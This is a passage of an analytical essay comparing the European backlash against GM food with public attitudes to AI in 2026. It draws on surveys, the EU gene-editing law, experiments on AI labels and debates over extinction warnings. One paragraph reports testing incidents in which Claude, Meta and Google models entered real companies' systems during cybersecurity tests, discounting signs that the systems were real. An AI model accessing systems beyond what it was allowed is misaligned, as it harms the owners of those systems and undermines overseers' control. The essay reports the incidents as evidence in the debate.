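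Etzioni and Woods also rely on opinion surveys that seem to show opposite trends. Woods names neither of the American surveys, but the figures match two by the Pew Research Center. In both the European and the American surveys, the question changed between the years compared.

| Survey | What interviewers asked about GM food | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 2005 | How worried are you about it? | 63% worried |
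| EU, 2010 | How worried are you about it? | 66% worried |
| EU, 2019 | Which food topics on this list concern you most? | 27% chose it |
| US, 2014 | Is it generally safe or unsafe to eat? | 37% safe, 57% unsafe |
| US, 2020 | Is it safe or unsafe, or do you not know enough to say? | 27% safe, 38% unsafe, 33% did not know enough |

In the 2005 and 2010 surveys, someone who was fairly worried about every food risk counted as worried about GM food, but in 2019 the same person might have chosen only pesticides and additives. *Europeans on today's food issues* (2019), from the EU's food safety agency, EFSA, offers only "some useful comparisons" with earlier surveys. Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2022) builds on the 2010 and 2019 surveys but compares its results only with those from 2019, where the questions were similar.

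The Genetic Literacy Project, which supports GM crops, points out that concern fell in all 28 member states between 2010 and 2019. The highest national figure in 2019 (45%) was below the lowest in 2010 (46%). The group takes this as a sign of a large fall in concern, but a change of question would also produce such a uniform drop. Between 2005 and 2010, when the question stayed the same, concern rose slightly.

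There is better evidence that most Europeans gave GM food little thought. When the 2010 survey asked people to name food risks in their own words, only 8% mentioned it, although 66% said they were worried when interviewers raised the subject. In 2019 it ranked well below antibiotics, hormones and steroids in meat (44%) and pesticide residues (39%) as a concern. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, objects that more than a quarter of Europeans is not a low figure. Many people probably never had much interest in GM food, though Etzioni may be right that interest has declined.

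Woods's American figures don't show a collapse of trust. Pew's 2020 question invited people to say they didn't know enough, and a third did. The share who called GM food unsafe fell even more than the share who called it safe. But in both surveys, more Americans considered GM food unsafe than safe, while GM soya covered nearly all of the country's soybean fields. Most Americans were eating GM ingredients without being convinced they were safe.

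### Whom did the British distrust?

Woods is right that the public once had confidence in biotechnology, at least in Britain. Durant and Lindsey found that press coverage was generally favourable and public support relatively high from 1973 to 1996. In the early 1990s shops sold vegetarian cheese made with an enzyme from GM yeast, and customers accepted it despite some campaigners' objections.

By 1999, a poll by the British firm MORI showed that people distrusted ministers on GM food. But Frewer and colleagues found that trust in the institutions responsible for protecting the public held steady through that spring's coverage. These results are compatible because ministers are not the same as regulators, and trust can be low without falling. According to Durant and Lindsey, the debate also covered whether the ministers responsible for biotechnology were impartial.

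Distrust of ministers can therefore help explain why Tony Blair's assurances persuaded so few people. It explains less well why perceived risk rose in early 1999 and then fell, since nobody has shown that trust changed along with it. The panic reading is better at explaining that rise and fall, but the legitimacy reading better explains why supermarkets and governments were slow to return to GM food afterwards.

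### Europe's new law on gene-edited plants

In June 2026 the EU moved some way towards Miller and Conko's position. A new regulation covers plants in which scientists have changed the plant's own DNA at a chosen point, and plants given genes from species they could naturally breed with. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical change to the EU's GM rules in three decades.

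The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes the two categories of plants that the law creates. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once regulators have verified them. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the GM rules. According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but all gene-edited plants remain under the existing rules until it applies on 17 July 2028.

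Plants engineered to tolerate weedkiller or to produce insecticide can't enter the lighter category. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* attributes this exclusion to Parliament. Those traits made GM soya, maize and cotton so successful, but they are also behind many of the critics' complaints about farming. The EU has partly accepted that the method of breeding is a poor guide to risk, while keeping strict control over the uses critics disliked most. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that disputes over patents and organic farming also continue, and that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no separate route to approval.

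Meunier (2026), a critic of the law, objects that companies will be able to sell plants in the lighter category without a risk assessment and with a label only on the seed, not on the food. European shoppers will then be unable to identify these foods, much as they were with GM soya in 1996. If the GM backlash was a panic, we would expect few of them to mind, but if it was a loss of trust, a food scare, even an unrelated one, could make them resent the missing labels.

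### The protests as a model

Charlie Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, studied the GM backlash in 2023 as a possible model for campaigns to pause AI development. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops, surveyed six expert historians, and then spent 10 hours on research into social movements. The main question was whether protests could lead the United States to impose a pause on its own within about five years.

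Harrison found that small protests were enough to attract attention to GM food in Europe. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's headquarters, but Harrison found no demonstrations in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Opponents also benefited from events with no logical connection to GM food, including the BSE crisis and the February 1997 news that scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep. They had allies in several national governments, and EU rules let a few strict countries hold up approvals for everyone. Some activists destroyed experimental crops, which made research more expensive. The number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though Harrison treats the destruction as only one cause of the decline.

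Harrison concluded that AI protests could shift public opinion but that a pause would be hard to achieve soon, mainly because campaigners lacked political allies who wanted one. Harrison recommended that campaigners talk about injustice instead of the probability of extinction, seek alliances with artists, and leave chip factories alone.

We can't tell from one successful campaign how often similar ones fail, and American activists achieved much less with the same "Frankenfood" label. Harrison was less confident about the lessons for AI than about the history. He warned that GM crops had little geopolitical importance, whereas governments see AI as part of a race between the United States and China. Supermarkets gave in to protect their sales, but Harrison doubted that boycotts would stop AI companies that were spending heavily without expecting early profits.

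Harrison did not try to judge whether a pause was desirable or whether the GM protesters were right. When a reader objected that experts overwhelmingly considered Europe's restrictions a mistake, Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated GM crops but said the concerns about AI appeared more legitimate.

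## Does the comparison hold for AI in 2026?

People compared thinking machines to Frankenstein's monster long before chatbots. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the fear that robots would turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex", and wrote stories about robots whose built-in laws forbade them to harm anyone. Politicians now use similar language. In September 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona warned that AI could become a "monster on the loose" (Blog for Arizona, *Gallego Warns AI Could Become ‘Monster on the Loose’*, 2026). *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (Hale, 2026) covered American lawmakers who wanted limits on AI before the midterm elections.

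In that headline, Dr Frankenstein raises the alarm. When Paul Lewis coined "Frankenfood" in 1992, he cast the scientists as the people the villagers had to stop. An essay in Undark, a science magazine, treated the reversal as suspicious and asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". Others still use the novel to criticise the people who make AI. The Star's *Fight AI’s Frankenstein fate* (2025) argues that Victor Frankenstein's fault was refusing to look after the creature once it was alive. According to Every, the director Guillermo del Toro wanted Victor in his recent film to share the arrogance of "the tech bros".

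### Ready-made monsters

*The Influence of Popular Cultural Imagery on Public Attitudes Towards Cloning* (Nerlich, Clarke and Dingwall, 1999) studied texts that appeared after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, and argued that science fiction influenced attitudes to both cloning and GM food. In 2000 the same researchers published a comparison of the two debates, using examples from British newspapers and websites. Writers on cloning could borrow stock characters, because fiction has many clones and artificial people. It has very few GM plants, so writers on GM food mostly played on familiar phrases and titles, as in "seeds of disaster". "Frankenfood" is also wordplay, and it linked tomatoes to a monster.

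As with cloning, critics of AI don't need to invent a monster, because films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* gave audiences dangerous machines decades before chatbots. But the GM backlash happened without much help from fiction, which suggests that a backlash doesn't require familiar monsters. Such monsters can also make a warning easier to dismiss. The Undark essay mentions Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, while arguing that the risk of catastrophe is low. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that science fiction distracts the public from what the technology can actually do.

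Americans now associate AI with chatbots more often than with robots or science fiction. For *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction.

### Disliked and widely used

If AI carried a stigma like that of GM food in Europe, people would avoid it as well as dislike it. The dislike is well documented. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five American surveys that recruited people at random, and excluded opt-in polls. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. The gap's size depended heavily on whether the survey offered a middle answer, as Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly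 wary of AI* and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) did. One poll outside Roser's five, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), found an even split.

| Survey (2026) | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned | 37% equally both |
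| Gallup, May | 39% more harm than good | 9% more good than harm | 52% equal amounts |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% more harm than good | 34% more good than harm | – |
| Navigator Research, October | 45% unfavourable | 46% favourable | – |

Navigator Research had found 51% unfavourable and 42% favourable only a month earlier, so its October result may not last.

The trend looks more like a dislike that formed early and lasted than like the uproar of February 1999. In the Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT spread, and has hardly changed since. In Gallup's surveys, the share who said AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, fell to 31% by 2025 and then rose again. The exception is adults under 30, among whom the share more concerned than excited has climbed from 31% in 2021 to 55%.

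Meanwhile, people kept adopting AI. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that about half of American adults used chatbots, including about a quarter who used them daily. The share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 16% of employees used AI at work daily in August 2026, and 32% used it at least a few times a week.

We can't tell from these surveys exactly how many people both dislike AI and use it. But if half of adults use chatbots and only 9% are more excited than concerned, roughly four in five users must have mixed or mostly negative feelings. Among people who don't use chatbots, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited privacy or accuracy. This pattern is closer to the history of GM food in the United States, where most people ate GM ingredients without being convinced they were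 safe, than to its history in Europe, where shops removed it from their shelves.

### The effect of an AI label

Researchers can separate dislike of AI from dislike of poor work by showing people the same material and changing only its stated origin. None of the studies of the word "Frankenfood" did this, so the evidence on AI labels is better.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when the disclosure said that a person had reviewed the AI's output, and even among participants who often used AI themselves.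 It fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

Other experiments found smaller effects. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 randomly sampled British adults a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. Half saw a note at the end saying ChatGPT had generated the article. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. It also made readers less interested in the policy, but it did not change their support for it or make them more worried about online misinformation. A strong stigma should spread to related things, as the stigma of GM potatoes spread to tomato purée, but the effect of this note did not spread in that way.

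*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied the true source and the label separately. People gave AI-written health information an average trust score of 3.92 when the label attributed it to a human and 3.78 when the label was accurate. Human-written information scored 3.62. Participants therefore trusted the AI's writing more than the human writing, but slightly less when the label said it came from AI.

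Much of the penalty seems to concern the person who used AI. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 participants judged a fictitious author before and after learning that AI had written the text. They came to see the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, especially when the writing was emotional or personal. According to MediaCat UK, an analysis of eight advertising studies found that disclosing AI cut click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points, and that people saw the advertisements as low-effort. The effect was stronger for handmade products. People who think less of an author for skipping the work have a different complaint from shoppers who thought GM food might harm them.

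The penalty may also be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. Robots provoked much more aversion (0.83) than algorithms (0.24), and in studies from 2020 onwards the overall average was only 0.12. But the most recent of these studies appeared in 2023, before much of the decline in young Americans' views of AI. Aversion also varies widely. Another meta-analysis, described by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment.

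### Who benefits and who can refuse

The first GM crops mainly helped farmers and processors, but AI gives many of its users a benefit they notice. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Gallup found in May 2026 that 65% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI reported a positive effect on their own productivity. If Gaskell was right that people tolerate risk when they can see a benefit, these perceived gains make a consumer revolt less likely and support Etzioni's prediction that resistance to AI writing will fade.

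A benefit to users does not make up for harm to other people, though. The Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Someone can find a chatbot useful for writing letters and still think AI will be bad for the country.

Figures for AI use are also weaker evidence of consent than sales of GM tomato purée were. A British shopper who disliked the GM purée could buy the conventional kind beside it. An employee whose company builds its work around AI may have to change jobs to avoid it. For now many can still decline, O'Brien and Sanders (2026) reported in *As AI use increases at work, many employees still choose not to*. Other uses are harder to avoid. Six in ten Americans read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, whether or not users ask for them. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found in *Americans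 Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, although people were more open to it when a human reviewed the work. A patient may have as little choice about whether AI is used as European shoppers had about GM soya in 1996.

This makes a supermarket-style retreat less likely, because AI companies can keep customers who resent the product. It also pushes opposition towards places where people can still refuse, most clearly data centres. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, and that voters in the 2026 midterms passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* cites a record number of cancelled data centres in the first quarter of 2026. Neighbours may object to higher electricity bills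 or environmental damage without having any view on chatbots, so the votes don't prove that AI itself is stigmatised. But they threaten the industry's supply of computing power, much as GM food lost access to European shoppers when supermarkets stopped stocking it.

### Accidents and rivals

Critics of AI can point to real incidents, whereas opponents of GM food never had a case of a product on sale demonstrably hurting someone. Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real, though it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies'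 systems during tests.

These incidents count against the view that fear of AI is just panic, since the companies themselves confirmed the failures. They bear directly on whether developers can control what they build, which is the question the Frankenstein framing raises, though they don't show that AI will destroy humanity. They have what Kasperson and colleagues call high signal value, because they suggest that nobody is in control. *If you don't think AI can wipe out humanity* (Obeidallah, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders drew that conclusion in August 2026, when he wrote to the heads of three AI companies that they were losing control of the technology and should pause.

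International rivalry, by contrast, makes a moratorium harder to achieve for AI than it was for GM crops. In 1999 a few environment ministers could hold up approvals for the whole EU, and the main foreign response was a trade complaint. A government that halted AI development would have to worry that its rivals would carry on. InternetUA's *Сенатор США закликав призупинити розробку передового ШІ через загрозу людству* (2026) raises this doubt about the pause Sanders wants, since companies in China and elsewhere are also building advanced AI. But rivalry gives people no reason to trust the companies, so governments could end up promoting a technology that most of their voters distrust.

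Harrison's other reason for doubting a pause, that campaigners lacked political allies, is weaker than in 2023. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes legislation that would permanently ban AI far more capable than humans and create a cabinet department to police the industry. The bill is far from becoming law, but opponents of AI now have a prominent senator on their side.

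### When the makers give the warning

Unlike GM companies, which assured the public that their products were safe, leading AI developers have warned that theirs could be catastrophic. In May 2023 leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. InternetUA reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that laboratories should be prepared to give up superintelligence if it threatened humanity's control over its future. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pushed back against talk of doom in an essay that Obeidallah contrasts with Sanders's letter, published the same day.

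Warnings from within the AI field make it harder to attribute fear of AI to outsiders' ignorance, whereas most scientists were reassuring about GM food. But a company that calls its product dangerous and keeps building it invites questions about its motives, a problem Monsanto never had. Skidelsky (2023) asked whether "our contemporary Victor Frankensteins" were sincere about slowing down or were "merely jockeying for position".

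In autumn 2026 President Trump and his adviser David Sacks each made a version of this charge. On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", although by November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they left the United States competitive with China. Sacks attacked a legislative plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Miller and Conko had made a similar accusation about GM crops when they included business lobbyists in what they called a "happy conspiracy" for regulation.

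Trump's charge is about whether the danger exists, and a company's motives can't settle that. Some of the people warning of it also have little to gain from AI sales. In December Sanders relied heavily on Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technology, and on researchers who had resigned from leading laboratories. Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry."

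Sacks's charge is more plausible, because large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would burden a small rival. But it does not fit every proposal. Sanders distrusts the companies' voluntary promises and wants a ban, which would hurt the leading developers most. A warning can also be correct even when it is convenient for a company, so each proposed rule needs judging by whom it would restrain.

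### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The Undark essay offers another reason for suspicion, which is that executives sacrifice less by talking about a hypothetical catastrophe than by dealing with the harm AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that this argument holds only if talk of extinction causes hype and investment, and the hype then draws attention away from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction.

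*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the effect on audiences. They ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the second they rated how likely the harm was and how serious it would be, and in the third they rated all three.

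Reading about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In the second, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gives some support to the idea that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. But the effect narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

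In 2024, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The two results are compatible, because the pollsters did not ask people to compare that fear with others.

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. They did not test the effect of months of coverage or whether the added fear lasted, and in the British surveys on GM food, perceived risk fell again when coverage did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also do not show what happens to institutions. A regulator with a fixed budget has to divide its staff between extinction risk and biased hiring software, even if a reader can worry about both at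 once.
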